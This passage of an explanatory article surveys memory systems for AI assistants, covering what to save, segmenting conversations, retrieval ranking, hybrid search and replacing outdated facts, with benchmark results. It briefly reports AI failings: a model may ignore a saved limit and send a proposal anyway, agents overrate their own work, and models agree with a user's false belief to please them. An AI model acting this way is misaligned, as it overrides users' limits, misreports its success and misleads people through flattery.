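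Extraction can also run as a separate job, so that saving doesn't depend on the working model interrupting itself. According to the blogger finisky, in *How Claude Dreams*, Claude Code checks the newest messages at the end of each turn for anything of long-term value, such as which package manager the team uses. Other systems wait until the session is over, when the outcome is known. If the user settles on Thursday for a meeting and changes it to Friday twenty minutes later, extraction after every turn saves Thursday first and then has to correct it, while extraction at the end can read both remarks together. However, another session that starts before then can't use the note, because it doesn't exist yet.

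### What to leave out

Claude Code doesn't save what it can derive from the code, such as the folder structure or the name of a function. A saved copy would be outdated once those details changed. A team's reason for dropping a database is more useful to save, because the code may show only that the database is gone.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, Claude played the video game *Pokémon Red* with a memory folder. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders, including one for every battle, item and character it met. Many were soon out of date. At one point it spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine, without moving in the game. Claude Fable 5 had nine files in two folders and a main file with its current goals. It recorded plans, routes and rules it had worked out, but not its money or position, since both are on the screen. It had won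 four of the game's badges, compared with one for Sonnet 3.7. Fable 5 is a much newer model and far better at most things, so the badges don't prove that shorter notes helped. The 17 steps Sonnet 3.7 spent on its files are more direct evidence that keeping too many notes can take time away from the task.

Notov similarly advises developers to store patterns relevant to the task rather than the conversation history. He also tells them to leave out passwords and personal information. A coding agent can follow that rule, but a personal assistant can hardly work without some personal information, such as the user's address.

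Notes that the assistant will act on need more detail than others. Suppose that on Tuesday, June 9, the user asks the assistant not to send a client named Almeida the proposal yet, because a colleague, Rita, still has to check the price. The assistant suggests sending it on Thursday. The user agrees, provided Rita has finished by then, and adds that the firm once sent an unchecked price and had to withdraw the offer.

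The bare fact that the proposal goes out on Thursday would be a dangerous thing to save. Besides the condition, expiry and source, OpenClaw recommends stating what the agent should avoid doing. In this case the note could read:

```
Do not send Almeida the proposal until Rita has checked the price.
Earliest date: Thursday, June 11. Delete this once the proposal is out.
Source: the user, June 9.
```

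OpenClaw recommends the same care for approvals, temporary limits, and work that passes to another person or session. It also warns that a note does not enforce anything, because the model might never read it, or might read it and send the proposal anyway. Firm limits can be set in OpenClaw's approval settings, which work outside the model, and exact reminders can be set as scheduled tasks.

### How much to save at once

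The conversation about Almeida could go into the store in several forms:

| Unit | What the store might contain | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts | "The Almeida proposal goes out on Thursday." "Rita is checking the price." | The condition that connects the two, and which Thursday |
| Topic segment | "On June 11, send Almeida the proposal if Rita has checked the price. The firm once had to withdraw an offer with an unchecked price." | The exact words, and that the assistant suggested the date |
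| Episode | The whole transcript | Nothing, but a later session has to find the passage and work out what still applies |
| Lesson | "Have a colleague check the price before a proposal goes out." | The client, the date, and that the advice rests on one incident |

A model that extracts facts after every exchange often lacks the context to understand them. For example, the user might say "if she's done by then" when the name is in the previous message and the date is in the assistant's reply. A model that summarizes the whole day at once has too much material and may leave out the condition.

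Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LYCHEEMEMORY V2*, try to find the natural size. Their system collects exchanges until the topic changes and then processes them together. To detect a change, it computes an embedding *e*<sub>t</sub> for each new exchange and compares it with the average of the current segment, *c*, and with the most recent exchange, *h*:

$$s_t = 1 - \max\big(\cos(e_t, c),\ \cos(e_t, h)\big)$$

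The "surprise" *s*<sub>t</sub> is high only if the exchange resembles neither. The system combines it with three other signals:

$$p_t = \sigma\big(w_1 N_t + w_2 L_t + w_3 d_t + w_4\,\phi(s_t) + b\big)$$

Here *d*<sub>t</sub> measures how much adding the new exchange would reduce the segment's coherence, *L*<sub>t</sub> grows with the segment's length in tokens, and *N*<sub>t</sub> grows with its length in exchanges. The function φ adjusts the surprise to what is normal for the conversation, the *w*'s and *b* are fixed weights, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The segment ends when *p*<sub>t</sub> passes a threshold, and no step requires a call to a language model.

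A language model then reads the finished segment once, so it can draw on the whole discussion of the topic when it breaks the content into short, separate statements. It replaces pronouns with names and days like "Thursday" with dates. Each statement becomes a record with a type (such as fact, preference, constraint or procedure), the people and topics involved, and a link to the original messages. The system also passes a short list of names and references to the next segment, so the model can tell who "her" refers to if the user keeps talking about the same person.

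On LoCoMo, the set of long invented conversations, the system with topic segments answered 89.2% of the questions correctly using GPT-4.1-mini and spent about 204,000 tokens per conversation building its memory. When Li and colleagues had it process every exchange separately, it scored 81.9% and used 850,000 tokens. Blocks of fixed length used the fewest tokens, 175,000, but scored only 82.4%. They did especially badly on questions about time (75.7%, compared with 86.6% for topic segments), probably because some blocks ended in the middle of an event. Processing several exchanges together therefore accounts for the token savings, and dividing them by topic accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. Only the version with topic segments did better than giving the model the full conversation without a memory system, which scored 84.8%.

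A topic segment is a good unit for storing what the user said, but useful patterns in what an agent has learned to do often appear only across several tasks. In *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), Wang, Mao and colleagues had a model read records of tasks on websites and extract recurring routines. The model replaces specific details with placeholders, so that several purchases become a general procedure: search for a product, open its page, and add it to the basket. The agent then doesn't have to work out the steps again, but the routine may fail when the website's layout changes.

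*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) saves strategies instead of sequences of steps. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded and writes a few short items, each with a title, a description and the advice. The method learns from failures as well as successes, which fits Anthropic's finding that notes on failures alone are not enough. Its weak point is the judgement, because a model that mistakes a failed attempt for a success saves advice to repeat the failure, and agents tend to overrate their own work.

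It is also hard to tell whether a lesson has helped. In Notov's demonstration, Claude reviews a program in which several threads write to the same list, and saves a note about it. In a new session it reads the note, reviews a different program and finds a similar problem. Notov presents this as learning across conversations, but Claude might have found the bugs without the note, because its review mentions that comments in the second program already pointed them out. The lesson also may not have applied to the second program. Claude observes that the program can't switch tasks between the operations in question, but still lists them as race conditions.

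### Notes that are wrong from the start

An omission is the hardest write error to find because the store contains nothing to check. Someone has to compare the store with the transcript, or notice that the assistant asks for the same thing twice. A lost qualifier is more dangerous because the saved note still looks complete. "The Almeida proposal goes out on Thursday" gives no sign that the original message included a condition. A link to that message helps, as long as the assistant follows it before sending anything.

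A model may also record a guess as a fact. In the database experiment, Sonnet 4.6 left loose files, each with a few untested explanations. Opus 4.7 merged its notes into one document and began marking which facts it had checked. Most of Opus 5's entries contained a rule and its evidence for it. This makes the notes much safer to reuse, though the evidence can still be weak. In the *Pokémon* experiment, Fable 5 threw seven balls at a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, and missed each time. It changed the timing of its button presses, caught one immediately, and saved a rule to change the timing after more than three misses. The rule may be right, but the catch could also have been luck.

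机器之心 describes a game in which a wrong note kept Claude from getting past Mount Moon. Claude had to cross the mountain from west to east and used a building near the western entrance as a landmark, but at some point it recorded that the building was on the eastern side. When it next left the building, it concluded that the mountain was behind it and marked the crossing as done. A few steps later it dropped off a ledge that it couldn't climb back up. Its navigation tool didn't show the ledge, so it decided that it had walked too far west, and kept the note. It fell back to the earlier path three times without reaching the next city. When the engineers gave it a corrected note, it went straight back to the mountain and got across.

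## Finding the right memory and bringing it back

Claude got across Mount Moon because the corrected note was in its context window when it had to choose a direction. An entry can get into the window in three ways. The software can load it at the start of every session, as Claude Code does with its index and OpenClaw with the user's profile. A program can select entries that seem relevant to the user's latest message and insert them before the model replies. Or the model can search the store itself with a tool.

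Text that the software loads at the start is always available to the model, but it has to be short. Automatic selection works with a much larger store, but the program has to pick out the relevant memories before the model has read any of them. A model that runs its own searches can retry with different words, but it first has to infer that there may be something to find.

OpenClaw uses all three routes. Its *Sessions and memory* describes one form of automatic selection. When a message arrives, the software checks it against fixed triggers and inserts the corresponding memory if the match is strong. Otherwise, it checks whether answering the message seems to require something from the past. If so, a second model searches the store and passes a short summary to the main model, or returns the word NONE if the connection is weak. This happens only in continuing conversations with a person,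 because hidden personal details could have unexpected effects in a background job.

OpenClaw also recalls notes on the current project automatically, but with a one-second limit. If the store is slow, the agent replies without the notes, and this may happen for several turns in a row. The agent can still call its search tool, which returns short extracts, and then open the file or the lines it needs.

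The agent in *AMA-Bench* (2026) combines automatic selection with its own search. It starts with the entries whose embeddings are closest to the question and judges whether they are enough to answer it. If they aren't, it follows links in a graph, or writes small programs that search for words and count them. In a sample of 200 questions, it used the graph for 10.0% and the word search for 23.5%. A convincing but wrong entry can lead the agent to judge that it has enough and stop searching too early.

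### Recency, importance and relevance

Whoever does the searching, something has to rank the entries. An influential formula comes from Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of a small town with 25 inhabitants, each run by a language model. As Su (2026), in *Learning Situation-Conditioned Thinking Policies for Long-Term LLM Agents*, notes, it retrieves memories by relevance, recency and importance:

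$$\text{score} = \alpha_1 \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_2 \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_3 \cdot \text{relevance}$$

Recency is 0.995<sup>*h*</sup>, where *h* is the number of hours since the software last retrieved the memory. For importance, a language model rates each new memory from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the memory and of the current situation. The software scales all three scores to between 0 and 1, and in the simulation each had a weight of 1.

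Suppose the user asks whether the Almeida proposal can go out, and the store contains these two notes, with values already scaled:

| Note | Age | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The user likes the new font in the Almeida proposal." | 10 hours | 0.951 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.751 |
| "The firm once had to withdraw an offer with an unchecked price." | 500 hours | 0.082 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.682 |

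The warning is more important and more relevant, but the remark about the font ranks higher because it is more recent. With these values, the warning would outrank a ten-hour-old trivial memory for only about 16 days.

A recency score multiplied by 0.995 each hour halves in just under six days. That suits a town simulated for a few days better than an assistant that works for months. OpenClaw's *Memory search* describes an optional decay with a half-life of 30 days, so a note 500 hours old keeps about 62% of its weight. Lasting files such as MEMORY.md keep their full weight.

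In the simulation, retrieving a note also makes it count as recent again, so notes that come up often stay easy to find, whether or not they are still true.

### Searching by meaning and by words

Embeddings are good at matching paraphrases but bad at matching exact strings. Two different permit numbers, for example, get similar embeddings. Keyword search has the opposite strengths. Its usual ranking formula, BM25, counts how often the question's words occur in an entry, gives rare words more weight, and adjusts for the entry's length.

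Hybrid search runs both an embedding search and a keyword search, then merges the results. One way to merge them is to add the scores. According to *OpenClaw Memory System Research*, a set of outside notes on the system, OpenClaw multiplies the embedding score by 0.7 and the keyword score by 0.3 before adding them. If the user asks about permit P-4471, an entry on a different permit might have an embedding score of 0.80 and a keyword score of 0, while the entry with the right number might have scores of 0.70 and 1.0. The embedding score alone would rank the wrong permit first, but the combined scores are 0.56 for the wrong permit and 0.79 for the right one.

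Adding scores works only if both are on the same scale. With OpenClaw's option for PostgreSQL databases, the raw keyword score *r* is usually tiny, so the software converts it to *r* / (*r* + 0.0027) before merging. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by ignoring the scores and using only each entry's position in the two lists:

$$\text{RRF}(d) = \frac{1}{k + \text{rank}_{\text{meaning}}(d)} + \frac{1}{k + \text{rank}_{\text{words}}(d)}$$

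The constant *k* is usually 60. An entry that ranks first in the search by meaning and ninth in the search by words scores 1/61 + 1/69 ≈ 0.0309. An entry that ranks third in both scores 2/63 ≈ 0.0317, so it is placed higher. The method favours entries that rank fairly high in both searches.

Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, compared the kinds of search on LoCoMo's invented conversations. Their hybrid version pooled the best ten results from each search, and GPT-5.2 then chose the best five. GPT-5-mini answered the questions, with these percentages correct:

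| What the store contained | Embeddings | Keywords | Hybrid, reordered by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pieces of conversation | 77.9 | 59.2 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts | 72.2 | 49.4 | 77.3 |
| Session summaries | 70.1 | 62.7 | 73.3 |
| Average | 73.4 | 57.1 | 77.2 |

Hybrid search scored highest every time, but its average lead over embeddings was only 3.8 points, and it needed an extra call to a strong model for every question. Some or all of the gain may come from that model rather than from the merging. Even with the best combination, only 29% of the entries retrieved were relevant, or one or two out of five.

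### The right subject on the wrong occasion

When a system compresses experiences into short statements, entries from different occasions look alike. *RaMem* (Yang, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure context collapse. For example, suppose Rita checked the price of one proposal in April and of another in June. The question "What did Rita say about the price in early June?" resembles both notes.

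Their system, RaMem, restores the occasion:

1. When it saves an entry, it adds the date of the event, any time the speaker mentioned, the start and end of the session, and the people, place and topic. The date of the event and the date of the session differ if, for example, the user talks in June about an offer the firm withdrew years ago.
2. When a question comes in, a language model separates what the user wants to know (Rita's remark) from the conditions that a valid entry has to meet (early June).
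3. The software looks for entries whose session overlaps with that period.
4. It puts these at the top of the list and other entries on the subject below them. If the model can't work out a period, RaMem uses ordinary hybrid search.

For a session from *s*<sub>start</sub> to *s*<sub>end</sub> and a period from *t*<sub>start</sub> to *t*<sub>end</sub>, the test for overlap is

$$s_{\text{start}} \le t_{\text{end}} \quad \text{and} \quad s_{\text{end}} \ge t_{\text{start}}$$

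A small margin around the period helps, because people often mention things a few days late. If the margin is too wide, the search returns the wrong occasions again.

Yang and colleagues compared RaMem with SimpleMem, another recent memory system, on questions from LoCoMo. SimpleMem ranked an entry from the wrong occasion first in 44% to 54% of cases, depending on the language model. With RaMem this fell to between 35% and 48%, which is still high. The gain was clearest for questions that referred to a particular time. With GPT-4.1-mini, the right entry was among the first ten for 81% of these questions, up from 63%.

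When they removed the session dates, the right entry was among the first ten results for only 57% of the questions about a particular time. When they shuffled the dates among the entries, the share fell to 24%. Wrong dates can therefore make a store harder to search than having no dates.

RaMem's lead over SimpleMem in the final answers is smaller than it looks. Yang and colleagues report that, with GPT-4o, RaMem averages 51.7 and SimpleMem 39.1 on a measure of how closely an answer's wording matches the correct answer. But RaMem's average counts every question equally, while SimpleMem's counts every category equally, even though some categories are much larger than others. When both averages are calculated the same way, the lead shrinks from about 12.6 points to about 7 with GPT-4o, and from 11 to about 5 with GPT-4.1-mini.

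### Evidence in several pieces

Sometimes no single entry contains the answer. *MemFail* (2026) gives the example of Amara, who writes postcards to a childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The search returned one entry about her writing them on "certain visits to places" and another about her postcard collection. When asked whether she would write one from a distant seaside resort, the model answered "maybe". The store contained enough information to work out the hometown condition, but the search didn't retrieve it.

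A graph can help by leading from one piece to the next. HippoRAG, named after the hippocampus, has a language model break texts into short statements such as "user – moves to – Oslo", and turns the people, places and things in them into points connected by links. To answer a question, the software starts at the points that match it and follows links at random, returning to the start now and then. The share of time it spends at each point is the solution of

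$$r = (1-d)\,p + d\,W r$$

Here *p* marks the starting points, *W* divides the value of each point evenly among its links, and *d* is the chance of following a link instead of returning to a starting point. This is personalised PageRank, a variant of the method Google first used to rank web pages. The software then ranks texts by the values of the points they mention.

In a chain of four points (new job, move to Oslo, Lisbon flat, parking permit), a question about the new job gives them values of 0.58, 0.31, 0.09 and 0.02 when *d* is 0.5. The permit gets a small share even though it has nothing in common with the question, while a note outside the graph gets none. But in a large graph, dozens of other points may be closer to the new job, and they would all rank above the permit.

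Once the search has returned the pieces, the model still has to put them together. Ma, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *MemChain*, trained a small model to do this before the main model sees anything. Suppose the user asks on June 11 whether the Almeida proposal can go out, and the search returns:

```
[12] Do not send Almeida the proposal until Rita has checked the price.
[13] Earliest date for the Almeida proposal: June 11.
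[18] The user likes the new font in the Almeida proposal.
[21] June 10: Rita has finished checking the price for Almeida.
```

MemChain first writes a plan of what the question requires, in this case the current state of every condition. It then writes a trace, a chain of statements that cite the entries and explain how they relate. One statement here would be that entry 21 fulfils the condition in entry 12. Finally, MemChain decides whether to keep each entry, drop it, shorten it or merge it with others. It can also add something that follows from the entries, such as the number of days between two dates. Here it would drop entry 18 and merge the rest into one sentence: the proposal can go out today, because Rita finished the required check on June 10. The main model receives only that sentence.

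On LoCoMo with GPT-4.1-mini, MemChain answered 69.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.7% for SimpleMem. It passed an average of 143 tokens to the main model, while SimpleMem passed 3,491. The total reduction in tokens is smaller, because MemChain's own small model also reads up to 24 entries for each question. Without the trace, accuracy fell to 55.8%. When Ma and colleagues gave the small model the same instructions without the training, accuracy fell to 49.4%, so asking a small model to organise its evidence isn't enough to get this result.

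Gains are uneven on questions whose evidence is scattered. In Ma and colleagues' results, MemChain scored 48.6% on the category that probably requires several pieces of evidence, compared with 41.5% for SimpleMem. The category is uncertain because the category names seem to be mixed up, judging by the number of questions in each. RaMem raised the score on such questions by 11 points with GPT-4o but by less than one point with GPT-4.1-mini. On LongMemEval, which has longer chat histories, MemChain did worse than simpler methods on questions about preferences. It scored 47%, compared with 63% for Mem0, perhaps because a preference is hard to reduce to a few statements of evidence.

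MemChain can't recover an entry that the search missed. In the case of Amara's postcards, it would have had nothing to work with.

### When nothing prompts a search

A user with a nut allergy asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but the request mentions neither nuts nor allergies. An agent that searches its memory only when it sees a reason to won't look up the allergy, and a program that retrieves memories by comparing embeddings won't find it either.

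Li, Du and colleagues (2026) built 125 tasks of this kind in *Keep It InMind*. In each, a user mentions a personal fact in the middle of a long history and then has 38 more sessions about other things. The researchers first ask the assistant for the fact directly, then ask a question whose answer should change because of it. In one task, a user who has a cat wants lilies for the table, but lilies are poisonous to cats.

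When GPT-5-mini had the fact in its context window, it took it into account 84.0% of the time. The six memory systems found the fact in 76% to 100% of cases when the researchers asked for it directly. On the indirect questions none got more than 14.4% right. The best known of these systems did no better than the rest:

- HippoRAG 2, the later version of HippoRAG, managed 5.6% or 8.8%, depending on the embedding model. Its graph can lead from the allergy to the macarons only if something in the store connects them.
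- A-RAG, in which an agent could take up to fifteen steps to search, managed 4.8% or 7.2%.

Some of these successes were luck or general caution. In its better run, HippoRAG 2 retrieved the decisive fact in one task out of 125 but gave an acceptable answer in eleven. Every system found more of the facts when it used an embedding model that represents each text with eight times as many numbers, but A-MEM, which gained the most, still found only 12%.

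A profile that the model could always see did help, raising the score to 68.8%. But someone has to decide what goes into it. An allergy belongs there, but a profile can't hold everything a user mentions in six months, and the systems in the test that already kept something like a profile alongside their search did not close the gap. The tasks are also extreme by design, because Li and colleagues threw out every fact that resembled its question. The results therefore show how badly search fails in such cases, but not how often they come up.

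OpenClaw's automatic recall is meant for a milder form of this problem. OpenClaw's *Active memory* says that most assistants wait until the agent decides to search or the user asks for it, which is often too late. This is plausible, but OpenClaw gives no figures on how often agents fail to search or how much the extra step helps. By default, the second model runs only if the message seems to call for a memory, and a request for a recipe probably doesn't.

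Su proposes training a small model to predict what a situation should bring to mind, without retrieving any record. Such a model might learn, for example, that a recipe request should bring allergies to mind. In one experiment, its hints raised DeepSeek's score from 0.789 to 0.868 out of 1. The method works best with patterns that have occurred many times, so it is less suited to facts an assistant should learn the first time, such as a user's nut allergy.

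### Found and then ignored

According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), even when an entry is in the context window, an agent may overlook it, misjudge where it applies, or follow an old strategy after conditions have changed.

Researchers disagree about how often a system retrieves the right entry and still answers wrongly. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports that in three memory systems, 61% to 62% of all errors occurred after the system had retrieved the right entry. Yuan and colleagues found that failed searches were more common. In their experiment, the search failed on 11% to 46% of the questions, while the model had a relevant entry and still answered wrongly on 4% to 8%.

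The difference probably comes from the questions. Yuan and colleagues mostly asked for facts from a conversation, which a model can usually repeat once it sees them. *MemSyco-Bench* includes tasks in which a memory contradicts newer evidence, or in which only one of several memories is valid, so the model has to decide how far to trust what it reads. An assistant has to both recall facts and judge how far to trust them. The mix of errors also changes as search improves. *Mem2ActBench* (2026), which tests whether agents fill in tool settings from memory, found that stronger systems left more retrieved entries unused, although failures to retrieve the right entry remained the largest group of errors.

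One tested remedy is to show the model where each entry comes from. When Yang and colleagues retrieved the same entries but removed the dates, people and places before giving them to the model, the score on questions about a particular time dropped from 59.6 to 56.3 with GPT-4.1-mini, and from 52.3 to 42.5 with the smaller Qwen3-8B. These details seem to help the weaker model more.

### Personal details where they don't belong

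An assistant can also use memories when they aren't relevant. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who often talks about cooking and asks for the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, two ways of transferring web pages. The user's interest in cooking is irrelevant to the answer.

Hu and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 100, with 100 meaning no unnecessary personal references. GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 without a memory, 77.6 with a plain search of old conversations, and 48.2 with Mem0. It scored 38.0 with MemU, which builds more elaborate summaries of the user. The memory systems returned entries even when nothing in the store was related to the question. The models then gave each token of the memories more than twice as much attention as each token of the question.

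*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the simpler design, in which the software gives the model all of a user's memories, about ten, at the start. For half of the 18 models, an irrelevant memory affected the answer in at least 53% of cases. This overstates the everyday risk, because the researchers searched for combinations that cause trouble and counted a case as failed if any of three attempts went wrong. The rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. GPT-5.2's rate was low partly because it tended to use its memory less, and it failed to make full use of relevant memories in 23% of the cases where they would have helped. Claude Opus 4.5 let irrelevant memories affect its answers in 18% of cases but failed to make full use of relevant ones in only 2%, so a model can use relevant memories well and still ignore most irrelevant ones.

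Pulipaka and colleagues measured two ways of keeping irrelevant memories out:

| Method | Irrelevant memory affects the answer | Useful memory missed or only partly used |
|---|---|---|
| Insert only memories with a similarity of at least 0.6 | from 50% to 0% | from 20% to 97% |
| Let a second model choose the memories | from 50% to 31% | from 19% to 27% |

The strict similarity limit is hardly better than having no memory. The second model offers a more reasonable tradeoff but requires an additional call. Hu and colleagues found the same tradeoff when they tried five ways of checking or condensing the entries after the search. The more effective methods improved the score for appropriate answers by up to 20% but reduced accuracy on ordinary memory questions by up to 8.5%. The gentler ones preserved that accuracy but improved the score for appropriate answers by at most 6.7%.

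Filtering by topic helps even less when a memory is on topic but should not decide the answer. For example, a stored note that the user believes a certain investment can't lose money is relevant to a question about investing, and a model may agree with that belief to please the user. In *PersistBench*, the median failure rate on such questions was 98%, and having a second model choose the memories barely changed the rate.

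## Replacing facts that are no longer true

Most notes about a person's life are true when the assistant writes them and become false later, unlike the belief that an investment can't lose money, which was wrong from the start. A stale memory is hard to spot because its text hasn't changed since it was true. The remedy is to supersede the outdated entry, but the assistant must first notice that something has changed and then find every entry the change affects.

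### How an address goes out of date

News of the move from Lisbon to Oslo can reach the assistant in several ways, and sometimes there is no news at all:

| Change | What happens | What the assistant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit correction | The user writes, "I've left Lisbon, I live in Oslo now." | The sentence and the old entry |
| Implicit conflict | The user writes, "The tram from Majorstuen made me late for work again." | Knowledge that Majorstuen is in Oslo and that people usually commute from home |
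| Expiry by date | The store contains "lives in Lisbon until the end of June", and July begins. | A calendar |
| Dependent facts | The address changes, and with it the time zone, the dentist and the currency. | Knowledge of what depends on an address |

Expiry is easy to handle if a program compares the date in the entry with today's date whenever it reads the store. A system that revises its memory only when the user writes will miss it, because nobody announces that July has begun. (A scheduled check between sessions also works.)

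Facts that depend on the replaced one are harder to update. The time zone certainly changes. The user will mostly pay in kroner from now on, but the landlord in Lisbon will still return the deposit in euros, and the user may see the old dentist once more in August. The assistant has no new value for some of these entries and can only stop relying on the old one.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, define an implicit conflict formally. An earlier message supports a belief *v*<sub>o</sub> about an attribute *a*, for example that the user's city is Lisbon. A later message *m*<sub>n</sub>, together with general knowledge *K*, rules this belief out,

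$$m_n \models_{K} \neg v_o(a)$$

but neither that message nor any other since the first one explicitly withdraws it. In a Type I conflict, both messages concern the same attribute, as with the Lisbon address and the tram in Oslo. In a Type II conflict, a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another. In one of their examples, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg.

### Add, update, delete or leave alone

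Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe how the original version of Mem0 revised its list of facts:

1. After each exchange, a language model reads the user's message and the reply, along with a summary of the conversation and the ten messages before. It extracts the facts worth keeping.
2. For each new fact, the software fetches the ten stored memories with the most similar embeddings.
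3. The model compares the new fact with these memories and chooses one of four operations.

ADD saves a fact that isn't in the store yet, such as the new job in Oslo. UPDATE extends an existing memory with details such as the name of the new firm. DELETE removes a memory that the new fact contradicts, in this case "lives in Lisbon". NOOP changes nothing and is the right choice when the user mentions the new job again.

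This works for an explicit correction. In the tram example, the model may save only that the user was late for work, which is not very similar to "lives in Lisbon". The dentist's name is even less likely to be among the ten retrieved memories. A successful DELETE also removes the record of Lisbon that the user needs for the tax return.

Mem0 has since dropped two of these operations, updating and deleting. According to *Platform*, Mem0's guide for customers moving to the new version, the system now only adds facts. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, it keeps both cities. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that comparing new facts with old ones was slow, and that updates and deletions sometimes destroyed information the assistant needed later.

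Mem0's score on LongMemEval's questions about updated facts rose from 79.5 to 93.6 with the version that stopped overwriting old facts. The company also changed the search and the treatment of the assistant's own statements in that version, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from keeping old facts. On BEAM, a test with histories of a million tokens, the new version scored 35.7 out of 100 for resolving contradictions, its lowest score in ten categories. If the store keeps both a user's old city and their new one, the system still has to choose between them when the user asks a question.

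### When a fact was true and when the system learned it

Zep, a commercial memory service, also keeps old facts, but gives them dates. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, explain that its graph software, Graphiti, stores four times with each link. Two record when the fact began and ceased to be true, and two record when the system learned of it and when it marked it as invalid. Suppose the assistant has known the Lisbon address since January 8, and the user announces on June 12 that the move is on July 1:

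| Fact | True from | True until | Learned on | Marked invalid on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Lisbon | 2019 | July 1 | January 8 | June 12 |
| Lives in Oslo | July 1 | open | June 12 | – |

Graphiti uses the time of the message to turn phrases like "at the end of the month" into dates. A language model then compares the new fact with related ones. If two facts contradict each other and the periods when they were true overlap, Graphiti records the old fact as ending when the new one begins. It always gives precedence to the newer information.

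With these dates, a search can return Lisbon as the user's home on June 20 and Oslo on July 2 without anyone rewriting an entry, and the record of the Lisbon years remains available for the tax return. The dates when the assistant learned each fact help explain its mistakes. If the user had mentioned the move only on July 10, the graph would show that the assistant recommended a restaurant in Lisbon on July 5 because it did not yet know about the move.

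The dates help only if the software uses them when it reads the graph. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gave Graphiti a series of facts that changed over time. Graphiti correctly marked the old version as invalid in 157 of 179 cases, but its default search ignored the marks. A model answered 59% of the questions correctly from the default results and 89% when valid links were listed first. Printing the dates next to each fact, as Rasmussen and colleagues' template does, would probably also have helped.

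Nothing in the graph contradicts the entry for the Lisbon dentist, so it stays valid unless the model makes the connection.

### 400 changes that nobody announced

To build STALE, Chao and colleagues had language models write pairs of statements in which the second implicitly invalidates the first. The pairs cover 104 attributes, such as location, health and working hours, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The final test has 400 scenarios, with each pair hidden in up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated chats. Three questions about each scenario make 1,200 in total. For the move to Oslo, they might be:

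- **State resolution:** does the user still live in Lisbon?
- **Premise resistance:** since the user lives in Lisbon, which gyms there would be suitable?
- **Implicit policy adaptation:** can you suggest a gym near me?

A model judged the answers and agreed with human judges 95.8% of the time. These are some of the results, in percent, with Type I before the slash and Type II after it. The memory systems in the lower half all used GPT-4o-mini.

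| System | State resolution | Premise resistance | Policy adaptation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17 / 3.5 | 1 / 0 | 22 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
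| Zep | 10 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 19 / 3 | 6.0 |
| A-MEM | 13.5 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 7.5 / 1.5 | 5.1 |
| CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

The strongest of these models date from early 2026, and newer ones may well do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always recognised a Type I change when asked about it directly, but it accepted the outdated premise in 70% of cases when the question assumed it. This is a problem for an assistant because users who have forgotten what they told it will ask questions that assume outdated facts.

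Apart from CUPMEM, only LightMem did better than GPT-4o-mini without a memory system. The full histories didn't fit in the plain model's context window, so Chao and colleagues removed only unrelated chats, which made its task easier. Still, the memory systems used the same model and should at least have made the right evidence easier to find.

LightMem's search returned the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions, but ranked the old evidence first for 88.2%. LightMem could have updated the old entry earlier, when the new evidence arrived. The old entry was among the three most similar memories in 60.5% of cases, but the model judged that only 3.3% of these entries needed an update.

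The expected conclusions in some of the scenarios are disputable. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The assistant is expected to conclude that the user has left Portland, but the user could be on holiday in Arizona. A careful assistant would ask before changing the address.

### Revising the store when the news arrives

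CUPMEM, Chao and colleagues' own prototype, settles conflicts when it writes to memory, so that the model doesn't have to do so in the middle of an answer. It sorts memories into a fixed scheme of life domains and smaller slots, such as home city or means of commuting. When a new session contains a possible change Δ<sub>t</sub>, CUPMEM collects the existing memories that the change might affect:

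$$C_t = \{\, i : z_i \in \text{Direct}(\Delta_t) \cup \text{Affected}(\Delta_t) \,\} \cup \text{Global}_k(\Delta_t)$$

Here *z*<sub>i</sub> is the slot of memory *i*. "Direct" covers the slots the change concerns, such as the home city, and "Affected" covers those a language model predicts will change with it, such as the commute and the dentist. "Global" adds at most *k* more candidates from the whole store.

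The model then decides whether to keep each memory, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark its current value as unknown. The Lisbon address would be marked as stale and replaced by Oslo. The current dentist would be marked as unknown, so the assistant would neither book an appointment in Lisbon nor make up a dentist in Oslo. The answering model treats active memories as current and stale ones as history, and it rejects any premise in the user's question that contradicts them.

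This raised GPT-4o-mini from 8.7% to 68.0%, with the largest gain in premise resistance. On questions like the one about a nearby gym, CUPMEM scored only 32% and 43%, well behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small model may be the reason, since CUPMEM scored 75% on these questions when *TRACE* (2026) ran it with a Qwen model on 60 Type II cases.

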